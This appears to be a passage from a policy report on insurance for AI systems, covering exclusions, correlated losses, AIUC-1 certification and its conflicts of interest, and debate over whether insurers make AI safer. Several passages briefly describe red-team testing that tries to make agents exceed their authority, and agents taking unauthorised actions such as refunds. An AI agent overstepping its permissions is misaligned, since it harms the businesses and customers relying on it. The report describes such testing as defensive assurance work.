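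Correlated losses are a bigger obstacle than uncertain prices. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $60,000 claim. If their mistakes are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $6 million a year and will almost never pay more than $8 million. If all 10,000 use the same model and it has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere at once, the average is still $6 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $600 million in a year when the model fails. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

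Developers may also replace a model while a policy is in force. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate the most capable models, because developers restricted access to them and public benchmarks had become too easy. By July, six months after its first set of exclusions became available, Verisk was drafting further ones for AI agents.

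Insurers also face legal uncertainty, because courts have yet to settle when a company is liable for what its AI does and how far the new exclusions reach. Testudo, another seller of AI insurance, calculates that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though few people used the technology in 2021.

CSIS judges these problems with the Berliner framework, a set of nine criteria from 1982 for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied it in October 2025 and found that generative AI failed three of them. CSIS always lists two of these as the maximum possible loss and *information asymmetry*, meaning that the customer knows far more about the risk than the insurer does, but it gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

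CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure, because an insurer that cannot see which models a customer uses, or whether its controls exist, cannot charge careless customers more. The other failures would become easier to repair once insurers had this information. This part of the diagnosis makes the strongest case for auditors, who could supply the information, and it is partly why CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations. An audit would help less with correlated losses, although an insurer that learned that all 10,000 retailers used the same model could sell fewer policies or set lower limits.

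CSIS overstates how much AI cover insurers have withdrawn. It reproduces a grid of 14 AI risks against eight types of business insurance, in which about 90 of the 112 boxes are marked "Excluded", and treats the grid as evidence of withdrawal. Many of those boxes pair a risk with a type of insurance that never covered it. Employment practices insurance, for example, would not pay for patent infringement with or without AI. The grid also comes from the Geneva Association's October report, published three months before Verisk's exclusions took effect.

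### Insurance for the AI developers

The largest AI developers can afford high premiums but still struggle to buy enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds. Kalinich said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity (capital insurers are willing to put at risk) for companies that provide AI models.

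OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered a *captive*, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive sets money aside for claims, but its owner still bears the loss. It also has little reason to demand an independent audit of its owner. An outside reinsurer that took on part of the risk might demand one.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the kitchen retailer paid $20,000 a year for the model behind its agent, it could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI of the $3 million that 50 misinformed customers lost. The cap has an exception for intellectual property claims, but not for injury, discrimination or defamation. An insurance exclusion can therefore leave a retailer with losses that neither its insurer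 nor the model's developer will pay.

### Whether exclusions create demand for audits

The hopeful view is that exclusions push companies towards insurers that check AI systems before covering them. The retailer's broker would point out the exclusion at renewal, the retailer would look for a specialist AI policy, and the specialist insurer would want evidence about the agent before setting a price. The first part of this happened with cyber insurance. Insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies and sold separate cover for it, although CSIS estimates that the new market took about 20 years to mature.

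In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% saw a need for such cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a business that pays $20,000 a year, though, 10% is only $2,000, which would not buy much of an audit.

The retailer could just as easily end up uninsured, and it may not notice the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, says many companies have lost protection without knowing it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). If the retailer does notice, it may struggle to replace the cover. Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product, one from a state-licensed insurer, filled the gap. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, had launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March, but the choice was still limited.

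The retailer may also decide it can afford a $60,000 loss and keep using the agent. CSIS warns that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Contractors show little sign of this yet. In a survey by the software company ServiceTitan, the share reporting a measurable business impact from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, though few contractors may have lost cover by then. If companies carry on without insurance, no insurer will ask them for an audit.

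John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and noted that there had been very few claims so far. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that where AI is part of an existing risk, it will be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If the agent had drafted the answer about returns and an employee had approved it, the retailer and its insurer could dispute whether the café owner's loss arose out of AI.

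Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when insurers offer broad cover, but its objection is still a good one. If insurers acted on it, they could create more work for auditors than exclusions would, because far more companies hold ordinary policies than specialist ones, and an insurer that kept AI in an ordinary policy could ask for evidence about it. Few insurers seem ready to do that. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risk.

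Exclusions are most likely to lead to audits when customers require suppliers to be insured. Business customers routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have insurance, so a company that sells chatbots to hospitals may need a specialist policy to stay in business. Not all business customers check, however, and a café owner buying ovens is unlikely to ask the retailer for proof of insurance.

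## Insurance policies that depend on an audit

A few insurers will cover an AI system's mistakes only after someone has tested it. If policies like these became common, they could create demand for audits without a new law. That would require four things to be true:

1. Companies want insurance for AI losses enough to pay for it.
2. Insurers cannot price that insurance without outside help.
3. An audit can tell good risks from bad ones.
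4. The audit saves a company more than it costs.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, bases its business on these premises. It writes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, tests agents against it, and arranges insurance for those that pass. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that it has since raised $40 million.

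### Whether companies want the cover

Most corporate insurance buyers in the Geneva Association's survey said they wanted AI cover, but they did not have to commit to buying it. Many may also think they already have it, since *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry estimate that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is still in older kinds of policy. A vendor whose ordinary policy would probably pay for its agent's mistakes has little reason to buy a second policy until its insurer excludes them.

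Vendors may have a stronger reason to buy cover if it helps them sell. In AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025), the company argued that businesses hesitate to use AI agents because they don't know which ones to trust or who will be accountable for mistakes. A vendor that can offer a certificate and a policy has an answer to both worries. Start-up founders were not all convinced. Their reactions to the certificate were mixed when AIUC launched, according to Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*

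Since then, some well-known companies have obtained the certificate. KPMG announced that it was the first Big Four accountancy firm to have an AIUC-1 certified AI capability. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine, an accounting software company, announced its certificate in November. But the insurance is a separate, optional purchase after certification, as Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out. These announcements are therefore good evidence that companies want the certificate, but weak evidence that they want the insurance.

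### How insurers can price AI without an independent auditor

Other sellers of AI insurance get evidence in different ways. Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, has its own specialists examine a system before agreeing terms. A vendor might promise customers, for example, that its fraud detector will catch at least 95% of fraudulent payments, and Munich Re pays if the system falls short.

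Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing AI models, sells liability insurance backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It assesses each model before insuring it, because the policy depends on how well the model performed at the start. When Armilla launched the policy in 2025, the Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy could pay for losses from that drop, but this coverage would not apply to a chatbot that was 85% accurate from the start.

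Testudo focuses on companies that use generative AI rather than those that build it, and draws on data about AI lawsuits. This approach depends least on testing any particular system, so it may suit a retailer that rents its agent from a vendor and can't give an auditor access to the model.

Insurers need evidence, but not necessarily an independent audit. When Munich Re examines a system, it performs a second-party check, because its own money is at stake. It does not need to publish the results, and the vendor's customers may never see them. An insurer with no evidence can still protect itself by charging a high price or setting a low sub-limit.

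An independent audit becomes more attractive when several parties want the same evidence. A vendor that asks five insurers for quotes would rather pay for one audit than undergo five examinations, and it can show the same report to its customers. This works only if the insurers trust the auditor as much as they trust their own staff.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, some of them optional, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC set them out in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

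AIUC uses an example close to the customer-service agent that pays refunds. Under AIUC-1, the vendor has to stop the agent from taking unauthorised actions through the software it controls. The vendor should check each action before the agent carries it out, keep a log, and limit the number and size of the agent's transactions. Human approval for sensitive actions, such as refunds above £200, is optional. At least every three months, an outside tester has to try to make the agent exceed its authority.

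Other requirements deal with invented answers and with leaks of one customer's data to another. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, AIUC-1 covers all three of the retailer's worries about the agent and requires outside tests of how the agent behaves.

Some requirements are easier to meet. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, a company must "implement or document" safeguards. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society.

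AIUC-1 also requires tests for invented answers but sets no maximum rate. The company grades the severity of its risks according to its own tolerance. A buyer therefore knows that someone tested a certified agent for false statements, but not how many it made. An insurer would need that number to set a price.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In early 2026, for example, it merged its requirement on approving system changes into a broader one on accountability. Frequent revisions let AIUC respond to new kinds of attack much faster than an ISO committee could. They also make certificates harder to compare, because two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements. If agents certified later have fewer claims, an insurer cannot easily tell whether the standard or the underlying models improved.

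### How an agent gets its certificate

AIUC divides the work with outside audit firms. An auditor reviews the company's policies and controls once a year, while AIUC tests the agent every quarter. AIUC then reviews the results and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI also audits companies' controls for the scheme. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. AIUC grants these accreditations itself, without oversight from a body like UKAS.

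In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' existing report on a company's controls (*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, The Professions Cloud, 2026). AIUC-1 gives accountants a ready-made set of criteria for AI, which they had lacked. The partnership may also bring AIUC-1 to many companies that already buy a SOC 2 report every year.

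The vendor decides which agent to submit. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor can also choose which tools and data the certificate covers. The refund agent's vendor could certify a version that only looks up orders and sell the retailer one that also issues refunds. A buyer should therefore check that the certificate covers the same tools and permissions as the agent it is buying.

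AIUC's own advice to the Financial Stability Board supports this caution. It wrote that testing the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled, and recommended reassessing a system after an important change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. Quarterly tests help, but an agent that changes the day after a test could run for nearly three months before the next one.

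### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for customer support and sales, announced that it was the first company to have an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Many of the tests were simulated attacks modelled on real failures. The policy covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

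ElevenLabs did not disclose the insurers, premium, limit or exclusions. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported that AIUC said at its launch that its policies would cover losses of up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less coverage. Without knowing the exclusions, a business that uses an ElevenLabs agent cannot tell which mistakes the policy would cover.

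It is also unclear how the test results affected the insurance terms. FinTech Global's *AI underwriting firm AIUC raises $15m to boost adoption* says that AIUC provides cover based on audit results. In the ElevenLabs announcement, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that insurers were offering AI cover to companies that earned the certificate. On that description, the certificate makes a company eligible for cover, and the vendor of an agent that barely passes might pay the same premium as the vendor of an excellent one. Vendors would then have little reason to do better than pass.

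### Whether the tests separate good risks from bad

ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests provide limited assurance because they average only about 417 per category. Even if the agents had passed all 417 tests in a category, and the tests had been a random sample of ordinary calls, the tester could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 0.7%. At that rate, a million calls a month would include 7,000 failures. ElevenLabs said that the tests confirmed its agents' robustness, but did not publish how many tests the agents failed.

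Testers also deliberately choose difficult cases rather than a random sample, which helps them find weaknesses but makes the results a poor predictor of claims. To estimate losses, an insurer also needs to know what the agent can do. An agent that fails 5% of simulated attacks may never cause a claim if it only books meetings, while one that fails 1% could be very expensive if it can send large payments. AIUC suggested measures for this to the Financial Stability Board, including the largest transaction an agent can make, how many sensitive records it can read, and how long it would take to reverse a mistake.

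Certification should be judged by whether certified agents cause fewer insured losses than similar uncertified agents. The ElevenLabs policy is less than a year old, so there has been little time to find out. An insurer would also learn very little from a year without claims among its first ten certified vendors. Even if each vendor had a 10% chance of a claim that year, there would be a 35% chance that none of them claimed.

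Another problem is that a flaw missed by a shared platform's tests could affect many agents at once. ElevenLabs' platform, for example, runs more than three million agents. AIUC warned of the same danger in its own field, saying that relying on a few assurance providers could cause "correlated false confidence". But ElevenLabs also says that agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way towards certification, and that one customer finished in four weeks. This makes audits cheaper, which could bring in smaller companies.

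### What an audit can save on the premium

An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of the audit. Suppose 100 vendors might each have a $1 million loss this year. Fifty are safe, with a 2% chance of that loss, so the expected loss for each is $20,000. The other 50 are risky, with a 10% chance and an expected loss of $100,000 each. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge every vendor $60,000, before adding its own costs and profit.

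A perfect audit would pass every safe vendor and fail every risky one. The insurer could then charge a safe vendor $20,000, so the audit would be worth up to $40,000 to that vendor. If the auditor charged $30,000, the vendor would save $10,000.

Now suppose half the risky vendors also pass. The insurer would be covering 50 safe vendors and 25 risky ones with the same certificate. Their expected losses total $3.5 million, so the premium after a pass would be about $46,667. That would save a safe vendor only $13,333 compared with the original premium, so a $30,000 audit would no longer be worth buying. A lenient auditor therefore weakens demand for audits even if nobody discovers a false certificate, because the insurer can offer only a small discount.

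The saving also depends on whether other vendors pass audits. Each time a safe vendor passes a perfect audit, the remaining vendors are riskier on average, and the insurer has to charge them more.

| Safe vendors that have passed a perfect audit | Premium without an audit | What an audit would save the next safe vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 20 of 50 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
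| 40 of 50 | $86,667 | $66,667 |
| 50 of 50 | $100,000 | No safe vendors left |

If a perfect audit cost $45,000, no vendor would want to go first, because the first audit would save only $40,000. Once 20 safe vendors had passed, the remaining 30 safe vendors would each gain $5,000 by getting audited too, and the gain would grow as more passed. An insurer could start this process by paying part of the cost for early customers, or a large buyer could start it by insisting on audited suppliers.

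Safe vendors can also leave the group by giving up insurance. A vendor with an expected loss of $20,000 may decide that a $70,000 premium is too high and go uninsured. Premiums for everyone else then rise just as they would after an audit, but no auditor gets work. This is most likely when audits are expensive, when customers don't ask for proof of insurance, or when the vendor couldn't pay for a large loss anyway.

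An audit saves less when the possible loss is smaller. If each vendor in the example could lose only $100,000, all the premiums would be a tenth as large, and a perfect audit would at first save a safe vendor at most $4,000. Small companies will therefore probably need cheap, standardised tests or an audit of a platform they share.

Some vendors will care more about winning customers who require insurance than about lowering their premium. If a hospital offers a $300,000 chatbot contract only to insured suppliers, a vendor would gladly pay $45,000 for an audit to get insured, even if the audit didn't lower the premium. ElevenLabs seems to have similar priorities, since its announcement focuses much more on persuading large businesses to use its agents than on the cost of insurance.

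### One firm with several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser reports that another critic, Zack Korman, argues this creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, if too many agents failed, AIUC could make the next version of the standard easier. It could also withdraw accreditation from an auditor stricter than the others. A company that fails also cannot buy the insurance, so AIUC loses two sales.

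Vendors choose their own auditors, which adds to the pressure on audit firms to be lenient, because they compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. Pollution auditors in Gujarat also erred in favor of the companies that paid them.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict. An ordinary certifier keeps its fee when a certified product fails, but a firm that also insures the product has to pay for the damage. The credit rating agencies did not have to cover investors' losses. If the founders are right, combining certification and insurance could produce more honest audits than separating them.

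This argument is a good one for a firm that bears the losses, but even then it has limits. An insurer cares about the losses its policy covers. If the policy excludes discrimination claims, the insurer loses nothing when the audit misses a biased agent. It also loses nothing when the harm is too small or too hard to trace for anyone to sue. And when a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC collects its fee but covers no losses.

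### Who bears the loss

The founders' reply also depends on who pays the claims. Coverager reported that AIUC says unnamed major insurers back its policies, and Mindgard mentions media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. If those insurers bear all the losses, AIUC's position is more like a broker's. A run of claims could still ruin AIUC, because the insurers would stop working with it, but that might take years. In the meantime, each new certificate brings in money and helps AIUC impress investors.

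Suppose a firm like AIUC earns $50,000 for certifying an AI agent and $30,000 in commission on a $5 million policy covering it. The firm suspects that the agent has a 10% chance of a total loss, while the insurer believes the chance is 2%. By the firm's estimate, the expected loss is $500,000. If the insurer bears all of it, the firm makes $80,000 by keeping quiet. If the firm has to pay 10% of any loss, its expected cost is $50,000, and it still makes $30,000 on average. The firm loses money by certifying the agent only if its share is above 16%.

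A buyer who hears that a certifier has "skin in the game" should therefore ask what share of losses the certifier bears. AIUC could answer by publishing its share and the number of claims on certified agents.

The insurers that back the policies have the strongest reason to want honest tests. They could check AIUC's work by hiring another laboratory to rerun a sample of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and pay less commission if the results differed. They could also refuse to let the vendor choose the auditor. Either step would create work for auditors who depend on neither AIUC nor the vendor.

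### Why insurance is not a ready-made lever

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever to promote assurance uptake". Insurers and auditors need many of the same things before they can help each other much. Insurers will not rely on an audit until they trust the auditor's methods, and auditors have less reason to invest in better methods until insurers and other customers pay for them.

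The coalition still expects insurance to increase demand for independent assurance in the long run. It describes a "virtuous circle" in which each helps the other grow, partly on its own and partly with help from insurers and policymakers. But it thinks assurance has to develop further first. It also warns that insurance will mainly deal with legal liability and does not suit every kind of AI risk.

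When AIUC launched, insurers had no accepted standard for AI agents and no supply of auditors trained to use one, so AIUC created both. Combining the roles was probably the quickest way to start, and it has already given several audit firms a new service to sell. The case for keeping the roles together gets weaker as more auditors join. AIUC could begin separating them by letting an outside body accredit auditors, and it would lose little by doing so if its auditors are as good as it says.

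## Whether insurers make the companies they cover safer

Insurers demand audits so that they pay fewer claims, but a company can have fewer claims without having fewer accidents. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, 2025) argues that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Cristian Trout, 2026) replies that insurers can reduce harm if law and institutions help them. Trout now works for AIUC, which would profit if policymakers accepted the second paper's conclusions. AIUC did not fund the research, and Trout finished it before joining.

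### How an insurer can save money while people still get hurt

Suppose mistakes by the pharmacy chatbot injure ten customers a year, and five of them win $100,000 each. The company's insurer pays $500,000. A thorough outside review of the chatbot's answers would cost $150,000 and prevent half the injuries. The insurer would save $250,000 in claims, or $100,000 after paying for the review.

The insurer could instead spend $50,000 on lawyers who reword the chatbot's warnings and keep damaging documents out of court. Ten customers a year would still go to hospital, but if only two of them won their cases, claims would fall to $200,000 and the insurer would be $250,000 ahead. Halving the injuries would then save only another $100,000, so the review would no longer be worth buying.

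If strict liability instead made the company pay all ten customers, claims would start at $1 million, the review would save $500,000, and lawyers would have much less to dispute. For this reason, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls for clear and strict liability wherever governments rely on insurers to promote safety. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability is expensive. Many victims already have health insurance, so customers would pay for the same injury twice, through their own premiums and through higher prices.

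### The two cases

Schwarcz and Wolff mainly argue that insurers cannot reward safety they cannot measure. Companies have strong reasons to hide AI failures, so insurers have few records to learn from, and the technology changes so fast that old records soon become misleading. Inspecting an AI system takes expertise that most insurers lack and money that they will be reluctant to spend while competing for customers in a growing market. They will probably set premiums by a company's size and industry, so a company that invests heavily in safety would pay the same as a careless rival of the same size in the same industry.

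Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt, with some exceptions, that insurers will create demand for AI audits. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they note that crashes of self-driving cars are hard to hide and may become frequent enough for insurers to predict. They are much more pessimistic about chatbots and agents, whose failures vary widely and often stay private. They still want governments to require companies to report harms and to carry out audits and tests early on.

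Trout answers that every new risk lacks data at first, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply. Trout also thinks AI developers already have poor incentives, because they are racing for a huge market, their rivals benefit from any safety research they pay for, and a bankrupt developer cannot compensate its victims. An insurer is outside that race and must by law hold capital against rare, large losses. Cover may still make a developer less careful, but the insurer's demands can more than offset this.

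Trout reasonably argues that even crude pricing does some good for safety. If premiums rise with the number of conversations a chatbot handles, the company has a reason to deploy it less widely, even though the insurer cannot tell how safe the chatbot is. But such a premium gives the company no reason to hire an auditor, because a good report would not lower it.

### Fires, cars, factories and reactors

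Trout's optimism rests partly on industries that became much safer while insurers were active in them. Governments were active in all of them too, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement insurers caused.

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), UL wrote standards and certified products that met them, and its mark became an informal test of whether a product was insurable. Fire insurers also founded the association that drafts many American fire codes. CSIS notes that these codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them. Insurers then grade how rigorously each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly.

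The decline in electrical fires is weak evidence that insurers improved safety. In 1996 UL introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the national electrical code required these devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Safer appliances and newer wiring could explain part of the fall, and insurers no longer fund UL. UL's history more strongly supports the claim that insurers can create a testing body that survives without their funding.

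American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Trout and colleagues say that it contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but it did not exist for most of that century, and governments also improved roads, required seat belts and prosecuted drunk drivers. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and they attribute much of this to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted. This narrower claim is more persuasive because the ratings gave manufacturers a specific reason to redesign their cars, although federal standards also became stricter.

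Studies of individual drivers support both sides. Trout cites one study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, and another that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers had insurance.

Workers' compensation shows how much the liability rule can affect insurers' efforts to prevent harm. In the early 1900s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault and required them to insure. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories also modernised in those years, so it is unclear how much the inspectors contributed. But when an employer has to pay for nearly every injury, both the employer and its insurer gain more from putting guards on machines than from hiring better lawyers.

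Nuclear power offers the best evidence that insurers can judge the risk of a rare disaster. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. In 1992 an analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the truth. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, also inspects plants and charges riskier ones more.

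It is less clear that the insurers made the plants safer. Serious incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten, according to Trout, but several efforts may have contributed. The federal regulator tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another, and the operators' own insurance company rewarded good results with discounts.

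Studies of pollution insurance are a more direct test. On Trout's reading, insurance appears to have reduced severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it had little benefit for small, frequent pollution and sometimes made it worse. If AI is similar, insurers will do more to prevent disasters than to correct a chatbot's everyday mistakes.

### Twenty years of cyber insurance

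Cyber insurance is the closest parallel to AI insurance, because it also covers complex software that changes quickly and comes from a few large suppliers. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which protections worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year.

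According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Brokers and customers wanted a simple process, and an insurer that asked for more could lose business to its competitors. Because the answers revealed little about actual security, most insurers set prices by revenue and industry. An AI insurer under the same pressure would ask a vendor whether it tests its chatbot, without paying anyone to check the answer.

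Insurers have since agreed to require some protections, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for attacks. Trout takes this as proof that insurers can find safeguards that stay useful as technology changes. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Both can be right about cyber insurance, since multi-factor authentication is sensible even without claims data to support it, but AI has few safeguards that experts accept as widely.

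CSIS credits cyber insurers with deciding what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but also says that the market matured without the means to verify what customers did. Both can be true if insurers chose which security measures to ask about and then mostly trusted customers' answers.

That approach failed badly when ransomware claims surged and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Trout attributes the unexpected losses largely to the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic cannot fully explain it. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers could have reduced the losses by requiring multi-factor authentication earlier.

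Insurers have also begun to scan their customers' systems continuously from outside, and some get data from cloud providers. A scan can find an unpatched server that a questionnaire would miss, but it can't show whether the company's staff know what to do in an attack. An insurer covering AI could send test questions to a retailer's public chatbot every night, but would need access to the retailer's records to check its refunds. Insurers or their contractors do the scanning, so it can take the place of an independent audit.

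Trout and colleagues argue that active insurers have fewer and smaller claims. Their main evidence is the *loss ratio*, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the five with the lowest ratios averaged 29%. The gap between the best five and the worst five widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks were widespread.

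This is weak evidence of better security. The comparison sorts insurers by their loss ratios, so some would look good through luck alone. Prices also affect the ratio. An insurer that collects $10 million and pays out $5 million has a ratio of 50%. If it doubles its prices and keeps its customers, the ratio falls to 25%, even though hackers do just as much damage. An insurer can also improve its ratio by turning away careless companies, which remain as easy to attack as before.

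A survey of German businesses is more useful because it compares losses. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. Insurers may have helped, but the companies that bought cover may already have been improving their security. A better test would follow similar companies before and after some of their insurers imposed a new requirement.

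Cyber insurance can be profitable whether or not it improves security. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Trout concludes that insurers price the market as a whole fairly well, but accepts that this is weak evidence of how well they price each customer. Insurers also limit what they cover. In the average breach, an insured company recovers only 28% of its losses, so its insurer has little financial reason to prevent the rest.

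Both sides agree that the most harmful practice occurs after an attack, when an insurer may supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company. The lawyers do this because a plaintiff could use the findings as evidence of negligence. The company then may not learn how the attackers got in. Insurers lose too, because their claims records often don't show which safeguards were in place. If AI insurers behave the same way, they may prefer auditors who write down as little as possible.

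Trout proposes combining disclosure laws with clearer liability, while Schwarcz and Wolff want mandatory reporting and direct safety rules. None of them expects insurers to solve the problem alone.

### Why the largest losses are a separate problem

An insurer has a financial interest in preventing losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $2 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $20 million. The insurer would pay for a $5 million audit that halved the risk, but not for a $50 million safety programme that eliminated it, even though the programme would save the public far more than it cost.

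A developer's own financial incentive to prevent harm is also limited to what it can pay, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out. But the richest developers are worth far more than $2 billion, so they already have more to lose than an insurer whose coverage is capped at that amount. To make them safer, the insurer would have to contribute something besides money, such as a less optimistic view of the risk.

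Trout thinks that insurance would make companies safer, and that insurers are most useful with rare disasters. With small, frequent losses, insurers can learn from claims as they come in, but one catastrophe could ruin them, so they have to study the danger in advance. This works only for dangers they have thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised prices. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

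Insurers that anticipate an AI catastrophe are more likely to exclude it from their policies than to study it. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of roughly 6–10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Trout and colleagues think private insurers as a whole could just about absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. Governments would bear most of any larger loss.

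### A mutual, compulsory cover and a federal backstop

Trout's preferred solution is a *mutual*, an insurance company that its customers own. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, traces American mutuals to 1752, when Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia that encouraged people to build in brick. In an AI mutual, each developer would pay according to its activity and risk. Every member would help pay for a disaster at any other, so each would have a reason to insist that the others follow good safety practices. Members could also lend the mutual their engineers.

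Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, have a good record, and Trout finds that nearly all the best-known examples of insurers acting as private regulators involve them. But the nuclear operators that formed one mostly served different regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Developers in a mutual would also own the insurer that decided how strictly to audit them. Trout points out that no single member would control the board. That would restrain one reckless company, but it would not help if all the members wanted lenient audits.

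Governments could also make cover compulsory, and Trout compares two ways of doing so. If many AI companies had to buy about $100 million of general cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, which the policy could not exclude. They could not use captives to meet this requirement. If the developers failed to form a mutual insurer, the government could make insurers create a joint pool.

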